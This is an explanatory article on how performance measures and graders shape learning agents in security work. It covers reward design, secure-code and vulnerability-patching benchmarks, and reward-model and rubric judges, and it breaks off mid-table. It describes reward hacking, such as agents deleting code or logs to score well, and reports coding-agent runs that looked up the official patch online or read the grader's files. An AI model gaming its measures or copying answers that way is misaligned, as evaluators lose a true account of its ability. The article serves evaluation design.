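# Performance measures and critics for learning agents in security: how feedback shapes what they learn and how it is gamed

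## The parts of a learning agent and the terms used to judge it

A learning agent is a computer program that acts in some environment and changes how it acts in response to feedback. In computer security, such an agent might watch a company's network and cut off machines that an intruder has taken over, or write a repair for a flaw in software. Its designers usually write a criterion of success, called the performance measure, instead of specifying the right action for every situation. A grader, which can be a program, a test, a trained model or a person, applies the measure to what the agent does, and a training procedure adjusts the agent to raise its scores. Together, the measure and the grader determine much of what the agent ends up doing, including some things that nobody wanted.

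### From Meta-DENDRAL to the textbook diagram

The standard description of a learning agent dates from the 1970s, when researchers wanted one that would fit programs as different as a checkers player and an industrial controller. *A Model for Learning Systems* (Smith, Mitchell and colleagues, 1977) divided such a program into six components. The performance element does the task, and the instance selector picks the examples to learn from. The critic compares the output with a standard of performance, and the learning element turns the critic's assessment into specific changes. The blackboard, a shared data store, carries information between the components. The world model holds the system's fixed assumptions, including the standard of performance. *Models of Learning Systems* (1978), a longer encyclopedia article by Bruce Buchanan and colleagues, then described existing programs component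 by component.

Meta-DENDRAL, one of the programs in the article, learned to predict mass spectra, the patterns of peaks that an instrument records for different molecules. Its performance element applied the current set of rules to a molecule and predicted the peaks. The user supplied molecules whose spectra were known. The critic classified a rule as acceptable, too specific or too general, and recommended features to add to or delete from its conditions. The learning element searched the plausible rules and used the critic at each step.

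*Models of Learning Systems* describes three jobs a critic can do: evaluating performance, locating the cause of an error, and recommending a repair. A poker program of the period had a critic that did all three, including naming the bet the program should have made. Only evaluation is essential for learning, and the reward in most modern training does only that. The reward is a single number, and the learning method has to work out which actions led to it.

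The 1978 article also considers what happens when the critic is wrong. A learning element that fully adopts every verdict will converge quickly if the verdicts are sound, but one wrong verdict can leave it with a bad assumption that it never corrects. Smaller adjustments limit the damage but require more training examples. They help with occasional errors but not with a critic that always errs in the same direction, because averaging over many examples doesn't remove a consistent error.

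Most students now learn the design from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. In the third edition, the chapter *Intelligent Agents* credits Buchanan and colleagues and traces working examples to Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program. It keeps the performance element, the learning element and the critic, and adds a problem generator, which suggests actions the agent might learn from. Without a problem generator, the performance element would keep repeating whatever looks best given the agent's current knowledge. MIT's *A General Model of Learning Agents* (2004), a page of teaching notes, lists the performance standard as a fifth part.

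Russell and Norvig place that standard outside the agent. A chess program may detect that it has checkmated its opponent, but only the standard marks checkmate as good. The standard also has to stay fixed, since "the agent must not modify it to fit its own behavior". Similarly, the learning system in the 1978 scheme could not alter its own world model. The designer could, and routinely did after finding fault with the system's performance, so the article calls the designer the final critic. The article also cites the control theorist Tsypkin's remark that learning without a teacher is something of an illusion, since somebody defined the standard of quality before the learning began.

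### One cycle of feedback in a simulated network

For example, a learning agent might defend a simulated office network of ten workstations and a database server against a scripted attacker that tries to spread from machine to machine until it reaches the database. At each step, the agent receives alerts and login records. It can do nothing, disconnect a machine, reconnect it, or restore it from a clean copy. At each step, the performance measure subtracts one point for every machine the attacker controls and half a point for every machine offline.

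At step 12, an alert reports an odd login on workstation 4, and the performance element chooses to disconnect it. The simulator determines that the attacker did control workstation 4 and has now lost it, and that the employee who uses it cannot work. The grader, which plays the critic's role in the diagram, counts no machines under the attacker's control and one offline, and returns −0.5. If the agent had done nothing, the attacker would have kept workstation 4 and taken workstation 5, for a score of −2. The learning element makes disconnection slightly more likely after similar alerts. Occasionally, the problem generator forces a different choice, such as restoring the machine immediately, which may stop the attacker just as well and let the employee return to work sooner.

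This grader reads the simulator's own record of which machines the attacker controls, while the agent sees only alerts. No such record exists on a real network, so a grader there would also have to work from alerts and logs. Its criterion would then change from "few compromised machines" to "few machines with alerts".

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains agents with rewards, has standard terms for the parts of this loop. The state is the situation at a given moment, such as which machines the attacker holds and which are offline. An action is a choice available to the agent. The policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, and training changes this rule. An episode is one complete run, which here might last until the attacker reaches the database or until 500 steps have passed. The reward is the number the agent receives after each action, such as the −0.5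 above.

The return adds the rewards up. In the simplest case, as course slides from Rose-Hulman (2020) define it, the return is the plain sum of the rewards until the final step. Most methods also discount, which means that they give later rewards less weight:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

Here G is the return, r₁ is the next reward, and γ (gamma), the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. Even at γ = 0.99, a penalty that arrives at step 101 keeps only about 37 percent of its weight, and one that arrives at step 500 keeps less than 1 percent. Training will therefore do little to discourage carelessness that leads to a breach 500 steps later.

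### Outcome, measure, reward and value

Four things in this example are easy to confuse. The intended outcome is what the people responsible want, which is for the network to stay uncompromised and the staff to be able to work. The performance measure is the rule about points, which leaves out much of that outcome. It counts the machines an attacker controls but not what the attacker copied from them. The reward is the number the grader actually gives, which may differ from the measure if the grader has a bug. Value is a forecast of the return from a given situation.

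Reward and value cause the most trouble for newcomers, and *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) lists confusing the two first among its practical pitfalls. Suppose workstation 4 is offline. The reward is −0.5 whether the attacker has gone for good or has stolen an administrator's password but currently controls nothing. The value is much lower in the second case because losses are still to come.

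Many training methods learn an estimate of value and use it to guide the policy. This estimate is usually called a "critic" too. *Adaptive Critics and the Basal Ganglia* (Barto, 1995) uses the term in its title and describes an agent that has to improve "without the help of an ever-present knowledgeable teacher". Such an agent gets little guidance between rewards, so it uses a forecast of future rewards as guidance. "Critic" can therefore mean either the component that applies the standard or a learned forecast of what that component will award. "Grader" is a safer name for the first, and "value critic" for the second.

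The distinction between the grader and the value critic matters in practice. The grader should stay fixed during training, but the value critic has to keep changing, because the return to expect from a situation depends on how the current policy will handle it. When the value critic is too optimistic, the rewards that follow will usually lower its estimate. But no signal inside the training loop corrects a grader that awards points for the wrong thing, and the value critic will learn to predict those points accurately.

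### Gaming, incompetence and tampering

The standard example of a grader rewarding the wrong thing is a robot vacuum cleaner. In *Intelligent Agents*, the first edition of their chapter, Russell and Norvig (1995) considered scoring a cleaning agent on the amount of dirt it cleans up in an eight-hour shift. They noted in a footnote that a clever agent would bring in a load of dirt each morning and quickly clean it up. By the third edition, the agent instead reuses the same dirt, cleaning it up, dumping it on the floor and cleaning it up again.

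Gaming, also known as reward hacking, means raising the measured score in a way that does not serve the intended outcome. It does not require any intent to cheat, because training strengthens whatever behavior scores well. A cleaning robot scored on the dirt it collects can learn to dump the dirt and collect it again. A network defender that earned a point for every malicious program it removed could similarly leave one way into the network open and remove the same intruder's program every hour.

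Russell and Norvig fix the measure by awarding one point for each clean square at each time step, perhaps with penalties for electricity and noise. They generally advise designing the measure around what one wants in the environment rather than how one thinks the agent should behave. In the 1995 footnote, they also explain that people choose the bad measure because weighing dirt is easier than determining how clean a floor is. Dirt collected is a proxy, a performance measure that stands in for the intended outcome but may not match it.

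The repaired measure can still give the same score to very different behavior. An agent that does a mediocre job all day can match the average cleanliness of one that cleans energetically and then takes long breaks. This hardly matters for floors, but it does for the simulated network. An attacker who holds one workstation for a hundred steps lowers the score as much as one who holds all ten for ten steps, even though the second attacker is far more likely to have reached the database.

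*Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* mentioned this danger in 1995, but only in a footnote. Its fourth edition nonetheless says that almost all AI research until very recently assumed that designers could specify the performance measure exactly and correctly. The chapter summary now warns of agents that optimise the wrong objective, and recommends designs that allow for uncertainty about the true one.

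An agent games its measure when its score rises but the outcome does not improve. An incompetent agent, such as a defender that keeps disconnecting the wrong machine, gets a poor score as well as a poor outcome. More training will probably help the incompetent agent, but more training on the same measure tends to entrench gaming. Designers can't detect gaming from the training score alone, so they need a ground-truth score, which is an evaluation that they keep out of training and that is closer to the intended outcome.

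An agent's score on its training examples is weak evidence of how well it has learned, even if the score hasn't been gamed. *Learning Issues*, a chapter of David Poole and Alan Mackworth's AI textbook, describes two agents that sort examples into positive and negative. Both classify every training example correctly, but one labels all other examples positive and the other labels them all negative. Testing them on separate examples would reveal their mistakes, though the chapter adds that a test set only approximates performance on future tasks, which is what people care about.

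Tampering occurs when the agent changes the grader, the evidence the grader reads, or the record of the score, as when a defender deletes the log from which the grader counts intrusions. One way to separate tampering from gaming is to ask whether the same behaviour would still score well if an intact grader applied the measure correctly. The dirt-dumping vacuum cleaner would pass this test, but the log-deleting defender would not. The distinction is less clear in cases such as a defender that switches off a noisy sensor, and many writers use "reward hacking" for both problems. The remedies still differ, since gaming calls for a better measure and tampering calls for a grader that the agent cannot reach.

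### Why security is a hard case

Success in security mostly means that no harm occurs, which is hard to score. Reinforcement learning has a similar classic task, in which a cart moves along a track to keep a pole upright. Sutton and Barto, in *Reinforcement Learning*, note that the agent maximises its return by avoiding failure for as long as possible. A bad pole-balancing agent fails visibly within seconds, but a badly defended network can run for months without incident because nobody attacked it. If intruders appear in one episode out of a thousand, an agent that never does anything will get a full score in the other 999.

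Harm is also partly hidden. A month without alerts may mean that there was no intruder or that a careful one went undetected. Poole and Mackworth's chapter on the *Reinforcement Learning Problem* mainly treats a single agent that can observe the full state of its environment. In security, by contrast, the defender sees only part of that state and shares the network with an opponent.

The opponent also adapts. *Learning Issues* warns about test cases that fall between familiar examples when the agent will have to deal with situations beyond them, such as a new method of attack. Unlike the dirt in the vacuum cleaner example, an attacker also has every reason to look for places where the measure and the intended outcome diverge. The attacker's best move is to stay quiet if the defender has learned in training that it loses points only for alerts.

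Four kinds of security agent show how the gap between outcome and measure varies with the job.

| Agent | Intended outcome | A tempting proxy | What gaming could look like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network defender | The network stays uncompromised and usable | Few alerts | Disconnecting every machine |
| Secure-code writer | Software that works and has no exploitable flaws | No warnings from a code scanner | Leaving out the feature that triggered the warning |
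| Patch writer | The flaw is gone and the software still works | A known attack input no longer succeeds | Blocking that one input |
| Test-taker | Evaluators learn what the agent can do | The number of security exercises solved | Finding the answers instead of solving the exercises |

The patch writer seems to have the most objective grader of the four. A proof of concept (PoC) is an input or program that triggers a known flaw, and running one before and after the repair gives a clear result. However, a PoC tests only one route to the flaw, and an attacker may have others.

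## Choosing a measure that covers the whole security outcome

People who ask for a patch want every route to the flaw closed, including those that a PoC doesn't test, and they want the software to keep working. To turn an outcome like this into a performance measure, a designer has to list its conditions, find an observation that would reveal when each one isn't met, and decide how heavily to penalize each failure.

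A measure usually leaves out part of the security outcome it is meant to capture. A condition such as "no attack works" covers an unlimited number of attacks, but a grader can run only some of them. Other conditions are left out because checking them takes too many resources, or because nobody set a penalty for violating them. In security, the best-documented gaps involve rare attacks, software that stops working once it is "secure", and flaws that remain after the one attack the grader runs has been blocked.

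### Accuracy when attacks are rare

Suppose that 100 of every million events on a network are malicious. A detector that never raises an alarm is useless, but it classifies the other 999,900 events correctly, so its accuracy is 99.99 percent.

A second detector catches 99 of the 100 attacks and raises false alarms on 1 percent of harmless events, or 9,999 in total. Its accuracy is 99 percent, lower than the silent detector's. An agent that earned a point for every correct classification would therefore score higher by staying silent than by acting like the second detector.

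Precision, the share of alarms that are correct, reveals a different problem:

precision = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

Here p is the share of events that are malicious, d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate. For the second detector, 99 of 10,098 alarms are correct, a precision of about 1 percent. An analyst would have to review roughly a hundred false alarms for each real attack detected. Catching the one missed attack would hardly change the precision, but cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01 percent would raise it to about half.

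Precision also depends on the share of malicious events in the data. If a benchmark contains equal numbers of malicious and harmless events, the second detector's precision is 99 percent. With the same error rates, only 1 percent of its alarms would be correct on the real network.

One remedy is to weight the two kinds of error separately. Suppose a detector loses one point for each false alarm and C points for each missed attack. Over a million events, the silent detector loses 100C points and the noisy detector loses 9,999 + C, so the noisy detector is better if C is greater than 101. Plain accuracy sets C to 1, usually without anyone having decided that a missed attack matters no more than a false alarm.

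All of this assumes that someone knows which events were malicious, as the designers of a simulated network do. Outside simulations, designers often depend on detectors with high error rates. *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation* (Dai, Xu and Tao, 2025) compared several detectors on programs that had also been classified by hand. Its table covers 21 vulnerable programs and 21 secure ones. CodeQL, a widely used scanner that searches source code for known weaknesses, found 2 of the 21 vulnerable programs and raised no false alarms. The language model Llama3.3-70B flagged all 42 programs as vulnerable.

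CodeQL and Llama are almost equally accurate, at 23 and 21 correct out of 42, but they would be bad graders for opposite reasons. An agent graded by CodeQL could leave most of these flaws in place without penalty. If Llama were the grader, the agent would get the same verdict whatever it wrote, so it would learn nothing.

### Code that is secure because it does nothing

A model can avoid security flaws by writing almost no code. In one example, Dai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, an open model, to write a program that creates files containing random numbers. Its first answer passed all the unit tests, which are small automatic checks of what a program does, but it used unchecked outside input to create a directory, so an attacker could have written outside the intended folder. The researchers then repeated the task with CodeGuard+, a technique that steers a model toward secure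 code as it writes. The new answer contained only the import lines and a function declaration, which would pass any security test.

They found the same thing on a larger scale. They inspected the tasks where one of four techniques meant to make generated code more secure had turned working but insecure code from DeepSeek-Coder into secure code that no longer worked. Deleted code explained 60 percent of these cases for SafeCoder and 92 percent for PromSec, with the other two techniques in between. Such deletions can distort a security score. In *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* (2026), CodeQL rated 64.8 percent of SafeCoder's output as secure, but only 3.0 percent was both secure and functional.

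The obvious fix is to require the same program to be both functional and secure. *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* (2026) counts a program as useful only if it passes all the functional and security tests. This measure is suitable for deciding whether to deploy a program, but it gives a secure program that fails one of ten functional tests a score of zero, the same as an empty file.

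Dai and colleagues proposed a more gradual score called SAFE. An insecure program still gets zero, but a secure one gets (eᵖ − 1)/(e − 1), where p is the share of unit tests it passes. A secure program that passes half its tests scores about 0.38. The last few tests add more to the score than the first few, on the reasoning that a nearly complete program is much more useful to a developer than a half-finished one.

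### SecCoderX and the Effective Safety Rate

In *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model*, Wu, Du and colleagues (2026) included functionality in both the training reward and the final evaluation. Their system, SecCoderX, uses online reinforcement learning, in which a model keeps writing new programs during training and receives a reward for each one. They generated about 24,000 programming tasks in five languages, each designed to elicit one of 24 types of weakness. The model writes ten programs for each task, and a separate trained model checks every program for the targeted weakness.

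Security alone would be a dangerous reward here, and the paper notes that "empty code would always be 'safe'". But writing unit tests for 24,000 tasks would have cost too much. Wu and colleagues instead used a proxy for function, which is how closely a new program resembles the one that the model wrote for the same task before training. The full reward is:

r = r_format + r_vul + r_len + r_vul × r_len × (1 + r_ast)

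The format reward is 1 if the program has the right markers around it. The vulnerability reward, r_vul, is 2 if the checking model finds the program secure and 0 otherwise. The length reward, r_len, compares the program's line count with the original's. It is 1 if the program is between 30 percent shorter and 50 percent longer, −0.5 if it is between 30 and 50 percent shorter, and −2 if it is more than 50 percent shorter or longer. The last component, r_ast, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much of the original's grammatical structure the new program keeps, ignoring variable names.

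The product at the end is the interaction term. It is a bonus when a secure program is about the right length, a penalty when a secure program is much too short or too long, and zero when the program is insecure. The table shows four cases, assuming a structural similarity of 0.8 for every non-empty program and a checking model that makes no mistakes.

| Program | Format | Security | Length | Interaction | Total |
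|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure, about the original length | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3.6 | 7.6 |
| Insecure, about the original length | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Empty | 1 | 2 | −2 | −4 | −3 |
| Secure, 60 percent longer | 1 | 2 | −2 | −7.2 | −6.2 |

The interaction term widens the gap between the scores of a good repair and an empty program from 3 points to 10.6. With the term, a program that still has the vulnerability also scores clearly higher than an empty one.

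The last row shows how the proxy can penalize secure code. If a six-line function needs four more lines of checks, it exceeds the length limit, and the reward ranks the secure version below both an empty file and an insecure program of the same length, which would score −1. Resemblance to the original also doesn't guarantee that a program works, because if the original answer was broken, the model can earn full marks for length and structure by keeping it broken.

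For the evaluation, Wu and colleagues used a measure closer to the intended outcome, the Effective Safety Rate (ESR):

ESR = (1/N) Σ fᵢ × sᵢ

N is the number of programs, fᵢ is a functionality score between 0 and 1 for program i, and sᵢ is 1 if the benchmark's checker finds the program secure and 0 otherwise. ESR multiplies the two scores for each program separately. Suppose a model writes 50 secure programs that do nothing and 50 working programs that are vulnerable. Its average safety and average functionality would both be 50 percent, but its ESR would be zero.

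They compared SecCoderX with two earlier methods, ProSec and SafeCoder, on three open models and two security benchmarks, CyberSecEval and CWEval. These are the results for one of the models, CodeLlama-7B, in percent:

| Version of CodeLlama-7B | CyberSecEval safety | CyberSecEval functionality | CyberSecEval ESR | CWEval ESR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before security training | 64.45 | 36.29 | 20.96 | 18.96 |
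| ProSec | 77.00 | 13.91 | 9.64 | 13.56 |
| SafeCoder | 79.06 | 25.85 | 18.70 | 15.60 |
| SecCoderX | 73.56 | 38.64 | 25.81 | 18.07 |

A leaderboard that reported only CyberSecEval safety would rank SafeCoder first and ProSec second, although both made the model worse as measured by ESR. A separate test of general programming skill would not have revealed the problem either. SafeCoder raised CodeLlama's pass rate on one such test, HumanEval+, from 25.98 to 34.88 percent, while the model's functionality on the security tasks fell by more than ten points.

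SecCoderX raised the average ESR across the two benchmarks for all three models. The paper describes the gain as about 10 percent, which is relative to the starting score. The absolute gains were between 2 and 3.5 percentage points.

CWEval measures function better than CyberSecEval because it runs unit tests. CyberSecEval has none, so Wu and colleagues had another language model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, rate each program from 0 to 5. They checked 50 of its ratings by hand and report that the vast majority were correct, but they don't give a number. On CodeLlama, SecCoderX's advantage over the untrained model comes entirely from CyberSecEval; on CWEval, its ESR was slightly lower than before training. ESR on CWEval did rise for the other two models, both versions of Qwen2.5-Coder, from 30.39 to 34.31 and from 32.91 to 34.31.

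An ablation, in which the researchers removed one part of the reward at a time, only partly supports the design. On the larger Qwen model, removing the vulnerability reward lowered ESR by 2.61 points and removing the length reward lowered it by 2.30. But removing the structural comparison raised ESR by 0.54 points, even though average functionality fell by 5.55. This can happen because ESR gives no credit for function in an insecure program, and the lost functionality was in insecure programs. Someone who sees value in a working program with a fixable flaw would prefer to keep the structural comparison.

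The collapse in ProSec's functionality resembles gaming but is weak evidence of it, because no agent searched by trial and error for an easy way to score. ProSec and SafeCoder train on prepared examples of secure and insecure code, without online reinforcement learning. Their results show that pushing a model toward one half of an outcome can damage the other half.

The ablation didn't show an agent emptying its files either. When the length reward was removed, safety fell by 5.73 points and functionality rose slightly, whereas mass deletion would have raised safety and lowered functionality. The structural comparison may still have been enough to discourage deletion. Designers are right to close the loophole in a security-only reward, but the SecCoderX experiments do not show an agent using it.

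### One attack standing in for the cause of a flaw

Agents that repair existing software face a similar temptation, since removing a feature stops attacks on it. Graders of patches therefore often run some of the project's own tests along with the PoC. Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, studied how much such a combination misses. They collected 112 historical bugs from 84 open-source projects written in C/C++, Go and Rust, and put every patch through four checks:

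1. The project still builds with the patch applied.
2. The PoC runs ten times without causing the crash.
3. The project's existing regression tests, which check that old features still work, all pass.
4. The developer's test passes. This is a test that the project's own developers added when they fixed the bug.

They admitted a bug to the collection only if the developers' own patch passed all four.

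A bug in PHP's range() function, which lists the values between two endpoints, shows what the last check adds. PHP gives each data type a number, and the faulty code added the two endpoints' type numbers to decide whether to treat both as text. The type numbers for a decimal and an array have the same sum as those for two text endpoints, so the call range(9.9, []) made PHP read the array as text and crash.

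The developers replaced the sum with a direct check of the types. Another plausible patch raises an error at the crash site whenever either endpoint isn't text. Both patches stop the crash and pass the existing tests. But PHP should accept mixed endpoints, such as range(9.9, '0'), and convert the text to a number. The second patch rejects this valid call, and only the developers' test catches the mistake.

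Le and colleagues then ran three generations of Anthropic's Claude models on all 112 bugs, with the following pass rates in percent:

| Model | PoC | Regression tests | Developer's test | PoC passes that fail the developer's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7 | 97.3 | 43.8 | 43.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8 | 94.6 | 48.2 | 43.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2 | 94.6 | 60.7 | 32.7 |

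The best model failed the developer's test on about four bugs in ten, although the task looks nearly solved when judged by the PoC alone. The models score almost the same on the regression tests, which suggests that a project's old tests rarely cover the behavior that a security patch is likely to disturb.

Over the three generations, the developer's-test rate rose by 16.9 percentage points and the PoC rate by 12.5, so the paper's figures don't really support its claim that the developer's-test rate improved much more slowly. The claim is more accurate if improvement is measured by the share of failures eliminated. Opus 4.7 eliminated more than half of Sonnet 4.0's PoC failures but less than a third of its developer's-test failures.

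The last column also does not measure the share of patches that leave a vulnerability open, because a patch can fail for other reasons. The rejected PHP patch is secure as far as anyone knows, but it fails because it removes a feature. Developers also write such tests to enforce the intended design of their software, so a patch can fail for implementing a different but defensible behavior. Le and colleagues treat a pass as evidence that a patch matches the maintainers' intentions, not as proof that it is correct.

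### Patches that fall to a second attack

Evidence about whether a vulnerability survives a patch has to come from further attacks. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) points out that a patch can pass every replay of a known attack while the underlying defect stays reachable by another path. Functional tests don't help either, and *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes patches that pass all of them but leave the target vulnerability in place.

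*P2Patch* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs a simple case from the history of plexus-utils, a Java library that unpacks archives. If an archive contained a file named ../escape.txt, the library would write it outside the intended folder. In 2016 the developers added a check that the file's full path starts with the path of the intended folder, which stopped the reported attack. But if the intended folder is /tmp/x/target, the path /tmp/x/target_EVIL/f also passes the check, because it starts with the same characters. The developers closed this gap more than nine years later by requiring a separator after the folder's name.

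To measure how common such gaps are, Iranmanesh and colleagues had one AI agent patch a known vulnerability and another attack the patched program. In 41 of 101 runs, the patch blocked the first exploit but not a second one. They confirmed each attack by running it but did not automatically check that it took a different route from the first, so they call 41 percent an upper bound on the rate of distinct bypasses.

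P2Patch adds these second attacks to the measure by making each successful one a permanent requirement for the final patch. The evaluation scored patches on 324 handwritten attacks that were hidden from the agents and that the official fixes all block. Single-pass patches blocked 78.1 percent of these attacks on average, and P2Patch's patches blocked 84.7 percent.

The same hidden attacks exposed flaws in patches from earlier repair systems. LoopRepair, one of these systems, had checked each of its patches against a single crashing input and accepted patches for 30 of 40 vulnerabilities. It blocked every hidden attack in only 10 of the 39 cases that the researchers could score.

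Even the official fix is an imperfect standard. Iranmanesh and colleagues found 66 attacks that still worked after the developers' patches, affecting 40 of the 101 vulnerabilities. A measure that treats the official fix as correct would give a full score to a patch with the same flaws.

### What the agent knows before the test

A pass rate also depends on how much the agent knew when it started. When Le and colleagues told Sonnet 4.0 how to build and test each project, its PoC pass rate on C/C++ bugs rose from 72 to 92 percent. When they gave the agent the PoC's source code for Go bugs, its PoC pass rate rose from 69.4 to 95.2 percent, but its pass rate on the developer's test rose only from 41.9 to 48.4 percent. Most of the improvement was in passing the test it had seen.

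In some runs the agent found the whole answer. Le and colleagues describe three cases involving Claude Code, a commercial coding agent, running Sonnet 4.5:

- With web search switched on, the agent began work on a bug in a Go compression package with four web requests. The last of them fetched the official patch, and the agent went on to submit a fix that cited it.
- In an HTML-cleaning package, the bug report mentioned an earlier issue. The agent searched the project's version history for it, found a change containing the needed fix, and followed it almost line for line.
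- In an early version of the test setup, the agent could read a folder that belonged to the grader. A settings file there pointed to the official patch for a PHP bug, and the agent's edits matched that patch exactly.

The first two fixes passed both the PoC and the developer's test. A stricter test doesn't help against leaked answers, because a copy of the official patch passes every test that the official patch passes.

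None of this is necessarily misbehavior. A human developer would also look through the version history, and a company that wants its software repaired should be glad if the agent does. This also isn't an attack on the grader, which applied its tests correctly in all three cases. But the evaluators wanted to learn whether the agent can repair a flaw that nobody has fixed before, and a copied patch doesn't show that.

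Leaks matter more when developers train models on the successful runs, because training would then reinforce searching for the published patch. That strategy fails on a new vulnerability.

The measure can also fail a correct fix. In Fiber, a web framework, the agent fixed the code correctly and improved an existing test. The grader then tried to add the developers' version of the same test, could not merge the two, and recorded a failure. Such conflicts affected up to about 32 percent of cases in a full run, and the file-permission problem about 5 percent. Le and colleagues now restore the affected test files before grading, delete the old version history, switch off web tools, and keep the grader's files where the agent cannot access them.

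Other benchmarks often lack these precautions. Le and colleagues surveyed 13 benchmarks and datasets and found that none blocked internet access at the network level. Six included the complete version history, where an agent could look up the official fix.

### How other patching benchmarks define success

Three further benchmarks define a successful patch differently. *VulnRepairEval* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) requires only that the original exploit no longer works. *PATCHEVAL* (Wei, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) adds unit tests for the affected features. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (Ma, Rong and colleagues, 2026) uses several variants of each attack along with functional tests.

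| Benchmark | Vulnerabilities with runnable tests | What a patch has to pass | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 23 | The original exploit | Best model: 5 |
| Wei and colleagues | 230 | The exploit and unit tests | Best agent: 61 on the exploit alone, 53 on both |
| Ma and colleagues | 116 | Several attack variants and functional tests | Failed patches more often left an attack open than only broke a feature |
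| Le and colleagues | 112 | The PoC, regression tests and the developer's test | Best model: 101 on the PoC, 68 on the developer's test |

These scores can't rank the benchmarks by difficulty or the models by skill, because the models, programming languages and instructions all differ. The second and fourth rows do allow a comparison within each benchmark. Unit tests removed 8 of 61 apparent successes in one, and the developers' tests removed 33 of 101 in the other. The developers' tests probably removed a larger share because developers wrote them for the exact behavior that the bug affected.

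Ma and colleagues also give examples of both kinds of failure. One agent had to stop a language model from issuing a dangerous database command, ATTACH. It blocked the word everywhere, even in harmless queries that used "attach" as a name. Another agent made a chat program neutralise malicious web code in ordinary messages. This stopped three variants of the attack but not a fourth, because messages that were already formatted took a different path through the program. The first patch would have passed a test suite with only attacks, and the second might well have passed a test with a single PoC.

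### A checklist for a proposed measure

A measure is worth testing on bad agents before it is used to train a good one. In the simulated office network, the defender loses one point per step for each machine under the attacker's control and half a point for each machine offline. If the attacker gains one machine per step and reaches the database at step ten, which ends the episode, a defender that does nothing loses 55 points in total. A defender that protects the database for all 500 steps, with one workstation disconnected throughout, loses 250. With a plain sum of rewards, surrender therefore scores better than successful defense, so the measure needs a large penalty for losing the database.

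The following questions should expose most problems of this kind:

- What would a worthless agent score? Try one that does nothing, one that deletes or disconnects everything, and one that blocks only the known attack.
- Does a solution that experts accept get full marks? If it fails, the fault may be in the grader.
- What does a missed attack cost compared with a false alarm, and who chose that ratio? Does the test data contain attacks about as often as the real setting will?
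- Does the grader check security and function on the same piece of work? Separate averages can both look good when no single program is secure and useful.
- Which attacks and tests has the agent never seen? At least some should stay out of both its instructions and its training.
- What happens when a test can't run? A broken build or a timeout should not count as a blocked attack, and a fault in the test setup should not count as a failed repair.
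- Could the agent look up the answer on the internet, in the version history or in the grader's files?
- Which part of the intended outcome has no test at all? If nobody can measure it, somebody should review a sample of the agent's work for it by hand.

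## Using a trained model as the grader

People can review a sample of an agent's work, but training requires far more grades than they can give. One small training run in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) needed 76,800 grades. If no program can check the outcome either, developers usually have a second trained model do the grading.

A program can confirm, for example, that a security incident report has a title and mentions the phishing website, but not that the conclusion follows from the evidence. Okada, Oba and Yanai (2026), in *LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!*, interviewed 15 people who write, review or approve such reports and derived eleven criteria, including a clear conclusion, prioritized next actions and explicit links between evidence and conclusions. People apply such criteria differently. When a practitioner and one of the researchers separately applied the resulting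 checklist to ten real reports, they agreed on whether an item was satisfied for a little more than 60 percent of the items.

### Fitting a reward model to comparisons

A reward model is a neural network that reads a piece of work and outputs a single number. Developers usually fit it to human comparisons, because people find it easier to pick the better of two reports than to score every report consistently. The standard formula is the Bradley-Terry model, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952:

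P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores that the network gives the two reports. If report A scores 1.5 and report B scores 0.3, the difference is 1.2, so the predicted chance that an analyst prefers A is 77 percent. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the analyst's actual choice. If the analyst picks A, the loss is 0.26, and training raises A's score and lowers B's slightly. If the analyst picks B, the loss is 1.46, and training moves the scores in the opposite direction about three times as strongly. After training on many comparisons, the network can score reports that nobody has compared.

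Only the difference between scores matters. Scores of 101.5 and 100.3 would give the same 77 percent, so a high score means that a report is better than the alternatives, not that it is good. The network also learns anything that tends to accompany the analysts' choices, so if the better reports in the data are usually longer, it may give longer reports higher scores.

### Prompting a language model to judge

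Developers can use a general-purpose language model as a judge without collecting a set of comparisons. They give it the task, the agent's work and some instructions, and it returns a score or a verdict. They can change the standard by editing the instructions, but the verdicts also depend on preferences the model acquired in its own training.

In *Rubric-Based Assessment of Student Reports Using Small Language Models*, Kafle, Vykopal and Švábenský (2026) tested such judges on summaries by 35 student teams who had handled a simulated phishing attack at a fictitious university. Gemma3, a small open model, agreed with the instructors on 97 percent of the summaries about whether the team had reported disabling the phishing site. It agreed on only 69 percent for a criterion that required information about two incident reports, one from an outside party and one from an employee.

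### Adding up a weighted rubric

A rubric divides quality into criteria that the judge marks as met or not met. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), an early study of training on rubric scores, used language models to write 7 to 20 criteria per task and label each one Essential, Important, Optional or Pitfall. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, combine the verdicts with this formula:

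R = [Σ₊ wₖgₖ + Σ₋ |wₖ|(1 − gₖ)] / Σ |wₖ|

The weight of criterion k is wₖ, and gₖ is 1 if the judge finds that the criterion holds and 0 otherwise. Σ₊ is the sum over criteria with positive weights, which describe what the work should contain, and Σ₋ is the sum over those with negative weights, which describe what it should avoid. The result is between 0 and 1.

The table applies the formula to a phishing incident in which the team contacted the affected users but never reset their passwords. The first four criteria follow the rubric that Kafle and colleagues used. The weights and the last criterion are invented for this example. The honest report states that nobody reset the passwords, and the false report states that the team did.

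| Criterion | Weight | Honest report | False report, judge sees only the text | False report, judge also sees the records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describes both incident reports received | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
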